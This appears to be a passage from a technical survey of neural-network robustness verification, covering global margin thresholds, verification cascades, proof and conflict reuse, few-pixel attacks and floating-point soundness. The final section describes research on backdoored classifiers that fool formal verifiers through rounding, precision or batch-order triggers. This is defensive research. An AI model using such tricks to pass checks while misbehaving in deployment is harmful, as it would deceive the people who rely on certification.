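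In the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1$, the threshold is 2. Class A leads by 2 at (0.25, 0) and ties with class B at (1.25, 0), which is exactly 1 away, so an input with a margin of 2 can fail. An input with a larger margin can't, because the margin changes by at most 2 over that distance. Strictly, the tie makes the threshold the next number above 2 that the computer can represent. The centre, (0, 0), has a margin of 2.5, so the user can skip it. The point (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 1.5, so it needs a check, which it fails. In this network, every input below the threshold fails, because the robustness radius is exactly half the margin wherever at least one neuron is active.

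In the one-neuron network, by contrast, the guarantee is true but exempts no input in class A from a separate check. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, even the input with the largest margin in the class (about 4.55) isn't robust, so the threshold has to be above 4.55, and no input in the class reaches it. Inputs between 0.5 and 4.5, four fifths of the class's range, are all robust, but they still need separate checks because the steep stretch next to 0 sets the threshold for the whole class.

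### How VHAGaR finds the threshold

VHAGaR, the verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built, turns the problem round. A condition on all pairs of inputs is hard to give to a solver, so VHAGaR searches for the largest margin at which a failure exists:

$$\max_{x,\,x'} \; m_c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad m_c(x') \le 0.$$

The minimal globally robust bound is just above this maximum. The search has four parts:

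1. VHAGaR writes two copies of the network as one mixed-integer program, one copy for the input and one for its altered version. It solves a separate program for each rival class and takes the largest result.
2. It looks for relations between matching neurons in the two copies and adds them as constraints.
3. It runs an attack that changes the inputs as well as the perturbations, to find failures with large margins.
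4. The solver raises a lower bound on the maximum and reduces an upper bound until they meet or time runs out.

The second copy doubles the number of binary variables, so the relations between the copies matter. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. A neuron that doesn't depend on this pixel has the same value in both copies, so one binary variable can serve for both. If a neuron receives the pixel through a positive weight, its value in the perturbed copy is at most its value in the original. When the perturbation is bounded in the maximum norm, every pixel can increase or decrease, so such relations are harder to find.

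Unlike an ordinary attack, VHAGaR's attack has no given input, so it starts from up to 10,000 inputs with widely varying margins, taken from a dataset and from random noise. It then uses gradient steps to increase each input's margin and to try to keep its altered version misclassified. In the two-neuron network, the attack might find the pair (0.3, 0) and (1.3, 0). Class A leads by 1.9 at the first point and loses at the second, so the threshold must be above 1.9 and the solver can ignore all inputs with smaller margins. VHAGaR also uses the attack to suggest a starting value for a neuron's binary variable when the neuron has the same state in more than 95 percent of the failures found.

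If the solver runs out of time, the user has to take the upper bound as the threshold. Inputs at or above it are proved robust, at least one input at the lower bound fails, and the range between the two remains undecided.

Thresholds for individual rival classes are useful too. On one MNIST network, a black five-by-five square near the centre can't turn a 5 into a 4 if the 5 has a margin above 2, but it can turn a 5 into a 0 at margins of up to 13. A verifier checking a 5 with a margin of 6 could therefore skip class 4.

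### Results on image classifiers

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with a three-hour limit. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, after adding a binary search for the threshold to Marabou. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, apparently in units of the logit margin. In every setting, Marabou's average upper bound exceeded the largest margin any input can reach, so it would typically not have exempted any input from a separate check.

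VHAGaR was also 130.6 times as fast as Marabou, though this ratio depends partly on the time limit, because Marabou used the full three hours in 39 of the 48 settings it supported. VHAGaR was 78.6 times as fast as a plain mixed-integer program but only 1.7 times as fast as a version with the relations and without the attack, so most of the gain came from the relations. But none of the six settings in this comparison used maximum-norm perturbations, so the gain for ordinary perturbation balls could be much smaller.

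The next table covers all the maximum-norm settings. Each figure is a percentage of the largest margin any input can reach, averaged over pairs of a class and one rival class.

| Network | $\epsilon$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Largest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 0.05 | 57 | 58 | 73 |
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 0.1 | 80 | 81 | 73 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 23 | 44 | 30 |
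| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.1 | 49 | 59 | 30 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 30 | 59 | 46 |

On these averages, the upper bound is low enough to let any images skip a check in only two of the six rows. In both rows with $\epsilon = 0.1$, even the exact threshold would be above every image's margin. Skipping all the checks for an image is harder still, because its margin has to exceed the thresholds for all nine rival classes. The largest margin in a dataset also doesn't show how many images have margins above the threshold.

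The method is more promising for perturbations of only a few pixels. For a black five-by-five square in the corner of the image, the threshold of the largest MNIST network was only 2 percent.

### When meaningless inputs set the threshold

The threshold covers every possible input, including random noise that no camera would record, so one unrealistic input with a large margin and a nearby failure can raise the threshold for all the realistic ones. This seems to happen in practice. For the largest MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.05$, the largest margin with a known failure among 70,000 dataset images was 12 percent, about half the true threshold of 25 percent.

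Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen answer that one could restrict the proof to meaningful inputs, but that these generally have no formal description. Including too many inputs is at least safe, because it can only raise the threshold.

A description of the possible inputs, where one exists, can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose the reference inputs of the one-neuron network always lie between 1 and 5. Perturbations of at most $\epsilon = 0.5$ then cannot reach the steep stretch near 0, and the only failures are between 4.5 and 5, where the margin is at most 0.5. The threshold drops from 4.55 to 0.5, so no robust input in the range needs a separate check. Engineers often know the possible range of each sensor reading, so this approach suits control systems better than photographs.

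### Thresholds on the predicted probability

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold on the softmax probability of the predicted class instead of the logit margin. With two classes the choice makes no difference, because each margin corresponds to one probability. A margin of 2, for example, corresponds to 88 percent. With more classes, the probability also depends on the other logits.

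The method gives Marabou two copies of the network and replaces softmax with an approximation made of straight-line pieces. The approximation error is negligible for two classes, but can reach 0.171 for three. The method's error formula gives 0.5 for ten classes, which would make the method useless for recognising digits.

The experiments tested four networks with up to 50 neurons on tables of personal data. For the network that rates credit risk, a binary search took 45 seconds to find a confidence threshold of 0.75, to the nearest 0.05. The other three networks were robust at all confidences above 0.5.

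They used the same method to test fairness, which here means that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, never changes the predicted class. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they proved this for confidences above 0.999 and found a counterexample with a confidence of 0.969. The softmax approximation left the range between these values undecided. The proof took almost three hours.

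In their 2026 work on differential zonotopes, Athavale and colleagues scaled the approach up with TwoSafe, a verifier that bounds the difference between the two copies directly, layer by layer. For example, if both inputs of the two-neuron network range from 0 to 1, then $x_1 + x_2$ ranges from 0 to 2 in each copy. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 2, but with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the true difference is at most 0.2.

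TwoSafe proved a threshold of 0.7 for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs in 6,742 seconds, and a threshold of 0.99 in 182 seconds. Both proofs used $\epsilon = 0.001$ and covered only part of the input space. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, TwoSafe proved a threshold of 0.6 in 1.4 seconds at the same $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, it could prove only a threshold of 0.99. The 2024 method ran out of time or memory on all of these.

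A threshold can be so high that no input reaches it, as in the one-neuron network. TwoSafe found inputs above the threshold for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may not exempt any inputs from a separate check. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports thresholds that no valid input reaches for networks trained on census data, when up to four or five bits of each numerical feature could flip.

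Athavale and colleagues also propose a weaker property, which is violated only if the original and altered inputs both get confident predictions but of different classes. This property was easier to prove, and TwoSafe proved it on the activity network at $\epsilon = 0.01$ with a confidence threshold of 0.9. But it doesn't justify skipping local checks, because altering a confidently classified input may still produce a low-confidence prediction of a different class. The weaker property is enough if the system rejects all low-confidence predictions or passes them to a person.

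*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) instead studies an $(\epsilon, \delta)$ form of global robustness, which has no confidence threshold. Properties of this form usually limit how far the outputs can move when the input moves by at most $\epsilon$. If no logit can move by more than $\delta$, every input with a margin above $2\delta$ is robust. This threshold can be higher than necessary. In the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1$, class B's logit can move by 2 and class A's never moves, so a margin above 2 is enough, but the $2\delta$ rule gives a threshold of 4.

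### Networks that abstain

The networks of Leino and colleagues apply a threshold to their own predictions. Each one has an extra output, $\bot$, which means "not certified". Let $j$ be the predicted class and $K_i$ a Lipschitz bound on logit $i$. The extra output is

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\; \bigl(y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\bigr),$$

the highest level a rival could reach if it rose as fast as possible while the predicted class fell as fast as possible. The network abstains unless the predicted class's logit is above $y_\bot$. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever it does answer, the original network gives the same answer and is locally robust at that input.

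In the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1$, the Lipschitz constant is 0 for class A and 2 for class B. At (0, 0), $y_\bot$ is 2, which is below A's score of 2.5, so the network outputs A. At (0.5, 0.5), $y_\bot$ is 3, so the network abstains. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a looser bound of 4, which would make the network abstain on every input of class A.

Training therefore has to keep the bounds small. Leino and colleagues count $\bot$ as a wrong answer during training, which penalises unnecessary steepness. On MNIST, their network was correct and certified on 63 percent of test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. They also prove that if local Lipschitz bounds can certify a finite set of points for one network, another network exists that classifies those points identically and has a global bound that certifies them all, but training may not find that network.

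This approach needs no lengthy search for a threshold, but it suits networks trained for it, whereas VHAGaR can analyse an existing network. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) implements the approach in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The certifier computes a Lipschitz bound once for the difference between each pair of logits, and can then quickly check any output against any $\epsilon$.

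### Monotone networks: checking one corner

If an input does need a local check, the network's structure can sometimes narrow down where the weakest point in the surrounding ball lies. Suppose that, for each coordinate, increasing it either never reduces the expected class's lead over a given rival anywhere in the ball, or never increases that lead anywhere in the ball. The lead is then smallest at the corner where every coordinate takes its less favourable extreme, and running the network once at that corner gives the exact minimum. Each rival may have a different corner, so ten classes require at most nine runs instead of a search through the ball.

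The condition applies to the difference between two logits. Having each logit rise with every coordinate isn't enough, because their difference could still rise and then fall. The condition holds, for example, if the difference is the output of a ReLU network with no negative weights.

The two-neuron network meets the condition only for $x_1$, because raising $x_2$ raises one neuron's input and lowers the other's. This still reduces the search from the whole square to its right-hand edge.

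### Invertible networks: checking only the surface

For some networks, a verifier only needs to check the surface of the ball. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses networks that are homeomorphisms on the input region, which means they are continuous and one-to-one and have a continuous inverse. Examples include invertible residual networks and neural ordinary differential equations. Such a network maps the region's surface onto the surface of the set of possible outputs. If a verifier proves that every input on the surface gives a safe output, then every input in the interior does too.

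This requires a bounded, closed input region, as many outputs as inputs, and a suitable set of safe outputs. Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that every loop in it can shrink to a point. This is too weak with three or more outputs. For example, a thick spherical shell is simply connected, but if the input region is a ball and the network returns its input unchanged, the ball's surface can lie in the shell while its centre lies in the unsafe hollow. A convex safe set is sufficient. The safe set for robustness is convex because it consists of the outputs for which the expected class has the largest logit. A classifier with fewer classes than inputs can also qualify if it consists of an invertible network followed by a linear layer.

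Liang and colleagues test for invertibility by using interval arithmetic to show that the determinant of the network's matrix of derivatives is never zero. This proves only that the network is one-to-one near each point, not over the whole region. The safety conclusion still follows for a convex safe set, because a network that is one-to-one near each point can't map interior points to the surface of the output set. The test does not apply to ReLU networks, which aren't differentiable everywhere.

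The one-neuron network shows what can go wrong without the condition. For a ball around −1 with $\epsilon = 7$, both ends, −8 and 6, belong to class B, but all inputs between 0 and 5 belong to class A.

*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the condition to open maps, which send every open set to an open set. Only points on the surface of the input region can then map to the surface of the output set. The relaxed condition also allows the network to have fewer outputs than inputs. The paper's lemmas imply that a network qualifies if each layer's matrix can produce every possible vector of outputs and each activation function is continuous and strictly increasing. ReLU is not strictly increasing because it maps all negative numbers to zero.

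In a 2022 example with two inputs, Liang and colleagues needed 400 pieces to cover the edge of a square, compared with 10,000 for the whole square. Another network wasn't invertible on the whole region, so they cut the region into 40,000 pieces and showed that the network was invertible on 31,473 of them. The verifier then has to bound the network's output only on the remaining pieces and the region's edge.

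The saving disappears when the input has many dimensions. If a verifier cuts each side of an $n$-dimensional box into $k$ parts, the whole box has $k^n$ pieces and its surface has $2n\,k^{n-1}$, which is fewer only if $k$ is greater than $2n$. The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 faces, and each face fixes one colour value and leaves the other 3,071 free. Checking the surface would replace one verification problem with 6,144 of almost the same size.

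## Sharing verification work across many inputs

Every input that a global margin threshold doesn't exempt needs its own verdict, and verifying these inputs one at a time repeats a lot of work. Cascades and mini-batches reduce the repetition across reference inputs. Proof sharing, conflict reuse and covering designs mostly reduce it across the many queries that a single reference input can generate.

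### Running a fast verifier first

A cascade runs a fast verifier on every input and passes only the undecided ones to a slower, more precise verifier. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give the total time as

$$n\,T_1 + n_1 T_2 + n_2 T_3 + \dots,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $n_i$ is the number still undecided after the $i$-th verifier, and $T_i$ is the average time that verifier takes per input.

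In an example with invented numbers, a linear relaxation takes 1 second per input and proves 700 of 1,000 inputs robust. Running a complete verifier on all 1,000 would take an average of 59 seconds per input, or 59,000 seconds in total. The formula gives 1,000 + 300 × 59 = 18,700 seconds for the cascade, which is 68 percent less.

That is probably too optimistic, because the undecided inputs tend to be the hard ones. Suppose the complete verifier takes 20 seconds on each easy input and 150 seconds on each hard one, with 700 easy inputs and 300 hard ones. The average is still 59 seconds, but the cascade now takes 1,000 + 300 × 150 = 46,000 seconds and saves only 22 percent. $T_2$ should therefore be the average time over the inputs that reach the second verifier.

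Maleki and Adibi tested a cascade of a linear and a semidefinite relaxation on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each. The table gives the share of images proved robust, and the time saved compared with running the semidefinite relaxation on every image:

| Network trained with | $\epsilon$ | Linear | Semidefinite | Cascade | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite method | 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 42% |
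| Linear method | 0.1 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| Semidefinite method | 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| Linear method | 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 78% |

A cascade can verify more inputs than any of its verifiers alone, because each input needs only one proof. In the third row, the two relaxations verified entirely different images. The semidefinite relaxation is nominally tighter, but it missed images that the linear one verified, partly because its solver often failed to converge.

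Each reported cascade time equals the share of undecided images multiplied by the average semidefinite time, so Maleki and Adibi apparently calculated these times instead of measuring them. This may be a fair approximation for semidefinite programs, which have the same size for every image of a given network, but it would be poor for branch and bound, whose running time varies far more. The baseline was also much slower than SDP-CROWN, taking about five and a half hours per image for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

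Extra stages can make a cascade slower. Maleki and Adibi also split the semidefinite relaxation into three versions with progressively more constraints. On the first network at $\epsilon = 0.25$, the loosest version proved no images robust, and the longer cascade took 177 minutes per image, while the full relaxation alone took 156. The middle version proved as many images robust as the full one at all four values of $\epsilon$, in less than half the time, so using it alone would have been better than running all three in turn.

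Inputs that aren't robust go through every stage without being proved robust, so it makes sense to start with an attack. The cascade is complete only if it ends with a complete verifier. NNV's sequence of methods follows this pattern, but Maleki and Adibi used only incomplete verifiers.

### Verifying similar inputs together

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* introduces BaVerLy, a complete verifier that checks several perturbation balls at once:

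1. Run every reference input through the network and record which ReLUs are active.
2. Group inputs of the same class whose records differ in few neurons.
3. Bound each ball separately up to a middle layer. This gives one box of possible values per ball.
4. From that layer onwards, use a single mixed-integer program to look for a point in any of the boxes that leads to another class.

If no such point exists, every ball in the group is robust. If the solver finds one, a binary variable shows which ball's box it came from. The failure may be spurious, because a box can contain values that no input in the ball produces. BaVerLy therefore verifies that ball separately through the whole network, reusing the bounds it has already computed, and continues the joint check with the others.

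Joining the balls at the input would work badly. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so a box around both would contain many unrelated images. When the developers tried this on a set of 100 images, the verifier proved at most two of them robust in ten hours. BaVerLy settled the same set in 1.4 hours.

Large groups also create unstable neurons. In the two-neuron network, take the reference inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Both neurons are active throughout the first ball and inactive throughout the second, so the network is linear on each ball, and the exact worst-case margins are 0.1 and 2.5. In a box around both balls, the input to each neuron ranges from −1.4 to 1.4, so both neurons are unstable, and the linear bound on the margin falls to −0.1. Verifying the two balls together therefore requires case splits, which were unnecessary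 when each was verified separately.

BaVerLy groups inputs by which neurons they activate, because a neuron that is active at one reference input and inactive at another must be unstable in any region that contains both. It also adjusts the group size as it runs, favouring sizes at which it has verified the most balls per second so far.

The developers tested BaVerLy on five networks with 500 to 7,144 ReLUs, four trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. On sets of 100 images from a single class, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the balls one by one. In the best case, the time fell from 24 hours to 6. On the first 100 test images, which came from all ten classes, the speedups ranged from 1.4 to 2.6. The comparison used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that BaVerLy builds on, so it doesn't show how much time grouping would save with a branch-and-bound verifier on a graphics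 processor.

Grouping saves the least time when many joint checks fail. The smallest speedup on the mixed set was on a convolutional network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where only 69 of the 88 correctly classified images were robust. In one MNIST class, the images that needed separate checks had smaller logit margins than the rest, and at least half of them weren't robust. A user could probably save some time by keeping inputs with small margins out of the groups from the start.

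### Reusing parts of a proof

Proof sharing stores intermediate results called templates. A template is a box of values at some layer for which a verifier has already proved that the network always gives the expected class. For a later query, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If the resulting box fits inside the template, the proof is finished.

Templates built from training images have helped little with new images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* reports a maximum speedup of 1.21×, after several hours of preparation. Templates are more useful for many queries about one image, such as whether a small patch can change the class at any of several hundred positions.

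Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when this pays off. If a share $\rho$ of the queries match a template after layer $k$ of $L$, the saving is at most

$$\rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}$$

of the original time, minus the time spent on building templates and comparing boxes with them. In a seven-layer network, a template after layer 2 that matches 60 percent of queries saves at most 43 percent. One after layer 6 saves at most 14 percent, even if every query matches.

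Early templates would save the most work but are the hardest to build. Any neuron that is unstable in a query must also be unstable in a template that contains the query. If 20 queries each have five unstable neurons, all different, a template for all of them has at least 100 unstable neurons. The relaxation error is then often too large to prove anything about the template.

Das and colleagues measured how many neurons stay stable across queries in 12 networks with seven layers of 200 neurons each. Queries usually matched more often when they shared more stable neurons, especially in later layers and in networks with certified training. But in the early layers of a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, few queries matched even though many neurons were stable across them, probably because the ranges of values differed too much.

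Their tool, FastCert, tries templates on 200 sample queries per image and uses them only at layers where it predicts they will save time. The table compares it with an earlier policy that always puts one template at each of two fixed layers. Each network had 750,000 queries about ten images. A speedup below 1 means that templates made verification slower.

| Network | Matches, fixed layers | Speedup | Matches, FastCert | Speedup |
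|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified training against patches | 87% | 1.91 | 99% | 2.10 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5% | 0.91 | 89% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training against patches | 46% | 1.31 | 68% | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, conventional training | 0% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.99 |

Across all 48 settings, the fixed policy slowed verification by up to 14 percent where templates rarely matched, while FastCert slowed it by at most 4 percent. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. All these tests used incomplete verifiers, so queries that the relaxation could not prove remained undecided.

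### Reusing conflicts between queries

A complete verifier can reuse the conflicts it finds during branch and bound. A conflict is a combination of neuron states that the verifier has proved to contain no counterexample. NeuralSAT uses conflicts to shorten the search within one query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also reuses them in later queries about the same network.

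Their main example is the search for an input's robustness radius. The verifier tests one value of $\epsilon$, then tries a larger value if the input is robust and a smaller one if it isn't, and repeats until the remaining interval is narrow enough.

A conflict found for a larger ball remains valid for a smaller ball around the same input. The conflict rules out counterexamples with certain neuron states anywhere in the larger ball, which contains the smaller one.

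A conflict found in a smaller ball may not hold in a larger one. In the two-neuron network, the margin is $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ when the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. In the ball around (0, 0) with $\epsilon = 1.2$, this margin is at least 0.1, so this combination of neuron states is a conflict, and it remains one at $\epsilon = 1$. At $\epsilon = 1.3$, the point (1.28, 1.3) has the same neuron states and a margin of −0.08. A verifier that reused the conflict at this radius would skip a real counterexample. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore pass conflicts only from larger balls to smaller ones.

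This limits the benefit in a radius search. After proving a ball robust, the search never tries a smaller one, so it can't reuse the conflicts from that proof. It can reuse conflicts only from larger balls that the verifier failed to prove robust, where the verifier may have stopped early at a counterexample. If an attack finds the counterexample immediately, there are no conflicts to reuse.

Elsaleh and colleagues measured moderate gains when they added the method to Marabou and ran it on 1,000 MNIST images and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times. The number of radii found within the time limit rose from 160 to 185, though most of the images still timed out.

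Conflict reuse worked better when the verifier repeatedly cut a difficult input region in half, because all of a region's conflicts also apply to each half. On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. In a third task, finding a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the network's answer, reuse reduced the average size of the final set only from 849 to 844 pixels.

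Balls of equal size around different reference inputs never contain one another, so the method can't directly reuse conflicts from one ball in another. It therefore suits repeated queries about one input better than a single query about each of many inputs.

### Attacks on a few pixels

Some attacks change only a few pixels but can change each of them by any amount. To prove that no such attack on four pixels of an MNIST image succeeds, a verifier has to account for every choice of four pixels out of 784. There are

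$$\binom{784}{4} \approx 15.6 \text{ billion}$$

such sets. For each set, letting the four pixels vary over their full range gives a box that ordinary verifiers can handle, but checking every box is impractical.

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, checks larger sets of pixels instead. If the network's prediction stays the same when 50 particular pixels vary freely, it also stays the same when any four of those 50 vary, so one proof covers 230,300 sets of four. A collection of larger sets is called a covering design if every set of four lies inside at least one of them. With sets of 50, a covering design needs at least 67,832 sets.

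The smallest standard example has seven points. The seven triples

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

contain all 21 pairs exactly once, so seven checks replace 21. Coverings this efficient exist only for certain numbers of points. According to Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Calzone's coverings for four pixels were four times as large as the best known lower bound for sets of equal size.

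Larger pixel sets reduce the number of checks, but each check is more likely to fail. If a fast incomplete verifier can't prove robustness for a set, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones and tries again. For sets of four pixels, it uses an exact mixed-integer solver, so the method is complete. Before starting, it tests sample sets of each size to estimate which sizes will take the least time overall.

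Shapira and colleagues built CoVerD, which starts from an efficient covering of more points than the image has pixels and deletes the surplus points. For example, deleting 5, 6 and 7 from the seven triples leaves {1,2,4}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {3,4}, plus some unneeded single points. The sets now have different sizes, but every pair of the remaining points is still in at least one of them. CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

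In both tools, the check of a 50-pixel set lets all 50 pixels change at once, although the attack can change only four. If each pixel could lower a linear bound by 0.1, this check would lower it by 5.0, while the attack could lower it by at most 0.4. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) describe the smallest convex region that contains all permitted attacks and compute linear bounds over it. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

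FocusBranch, the verifier that Deng, He and colleagues (2026) present in *FOCUSBRANCH*, can start with all the attacks at once and split only the cases that remain undecided. For four pixels, it can proceed as follows:

1. Compute a bound that allows any four pixels to change.
2. If the bound is inconclusive, create one case for each pixel, in which that pixel and any three others may change.
3. Discard every case that the bound proves. Split each remaining case by fixing a second pixel, and so on.
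4. If a case with four fixed pixels is still undecided, solve it exactly.

Each case in the second step covers about 80 million sets of four pixels, so proving a case at this stage saves many separate checks. Fixing a pixel also tightens the bound. Suppose a linear bound is 1.35 at the reference input, and five pixels can lower it by at most 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Four of them can lower it by up to 1.4, which is more than 1.35, so the result is inconclusive. If the four must include the weakest pixel, they can lower it by at most 1.3, so the bound stays positive and the case is proved.

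FocusBranch can also require that some of the changed pixels come from a larger set, then split that set using a covering design. It tests sample cases in advance to choose where to start. On one network, with five pixels changed, the full method verified 61 of 70 images, compared with 49 when it only fixed pixels one by one and 56 when it only used coverings.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out images with a known successful attack. The table gives the number of images proved robust within 30 minutes each, or an hour for the largest network:

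| Pixels changed | Images tested | CoVerD with tighter bounds | FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 950 | 952 |
| 4 | 849 | 782 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 375 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 131 | 367 |

Part of FocusBranch's advantage over CoVerD comes from bounding many cases at once on a graphics processor, which CoVerD doesn't do. Deng and colleagues credit this batching for the gains on convolutional networks, where FocusBranch rarely benefits from starting with broader cases.

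FocusBranch works poorly when the bounds are loose, because most cases then need the exact solver. On one Fashion-MNIST network, it proved robustness to six perturbed pixels for only 4 of 47 images. For the largest network, which has 34,688 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network, verification was tractable only for three perturbed pixels.

### Which savings can be combined

The methods reduce different parts of the total work:

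| Method | Number of checks | Work per check | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Fewer slow checks, more fast ones | Unchanged | Only if the last verifier is |
| Mini-batches | Fewer, since one check covers several balls | Higher for a joint check, lower per ball if it succeeds | Yes |
| Proof sharing | Unchanged | Lower if a template matches | Not in the tests so far |
| Conflict reuse | Unchanged | Lower if conflicts rule out cases | Yes |
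| Covering designs and FocusBranch | Far fewer | Higher, since each check covers many pixel sets | Yes, with an exact solver for the last cases |

A user with 10,000 images and one value of $\epsilon$ could combine a cascade with mini-batches, but the two speedups would probably not multiply. A cascade removes the inputs that are easy to prove robust, which are also the most likely to pass a joint check. The remaining inputs would fail joint checks more often than those in the BaVerLy experiments, which used no cascade.

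## Errors that can invalidate a robustness certificate

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The program that classifies inputs in practice uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and rounds the result of almost every operation. A certificate that holds for the mathematical network can therefore be false for the program. If the verifier itself makes rounding errors or has a bug, the certificate can be false for both.

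### Rounding and the order of additions

A number has 24 significant binary digits in single precision (32 bits) and 53 in double precision (64 bits). Just above $2^{53}$, double precision can store only every second whole number. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a sum that shows the consequence:

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

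Both sums equal 1 in real arithmetic. In the first, the computer can't store $2^{53} + 1$, so it rounds to $2^{53}$ and loses the 1.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the program processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can also vary between runs.

A small change to the two-neuron network makes the order matter. Suppose the program computes class B's logit as $h_1 + h_2 + 2^{25} - 2^{25}$. In real arithmetic the constants cancel, so the input (0, 0) is robust at $\epsilon = 1.125$, with a worst-case margin of 0.25. In single precision, however, the numbers just above $2^{25}$ are 4 apart. At the point (1.125, 0), where class A's logit is 2.5, this gives:

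| Calculation | Class B's logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.25 | A |
| Single precision, adding $h_1$ and $h_2$ first | 4 | B |
| Single precision, adding $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $2^{25}$ one at a time | 0 | A |

Ordinary networks don't contain such constants, and rounding changes their outputs far less, so it matters mainly for inputs whose worst-case margin is close to zero. If rounding can change the margin by at most 0.001, a certificate with a worst-case margin of 0.5 is safe, but one with a margin of 0.0002 may be false.

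Because of such cases, the organisers of the annual competition changed their rules. They used to accept counterexamples that violated a constraint by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a counterexample's input must now meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the answer doesn't count against tools that proved the property. The organisers acknowledge that the verdict on a point extremely close to the boundary may still depend on the environment they chose.

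### False certificates for deployed networks

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard were the first to show, in 2020, that rounding in a network's execution can make a complete verifier's certificate false. They searched for inputs almost exactly $\epsilon$ from the decision boundary, according to Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding in the verifier instead. They built networks with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the answer for certain trigger inputs. The verifier missed the backdoor because of numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. Verifiers that rely only on sound bound propagation don't have this weakness, according to Szász and colleagues.

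Szász and colleagues then built backdoors that are triggered by how the network is run instead of by its input. They took an MNIST network and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version was 98.11 percent accurate in double precision and 0.11 percent accurate in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor with PyTorch, was 98.11 percent accurate when it classified ten images at a time and 0.11 percent accurate when it classified them one by one.

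They made three networks that respond to the order of additions and ran them in eight environments, which combined two libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. The first network misbehaved in five environments, the second in one and the third in none. They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed only if it certified no image at all:

| Verifiers | Precision backdoor | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
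|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the passes on the second order network to luck, such as wider intervals that happened to include the bad result.

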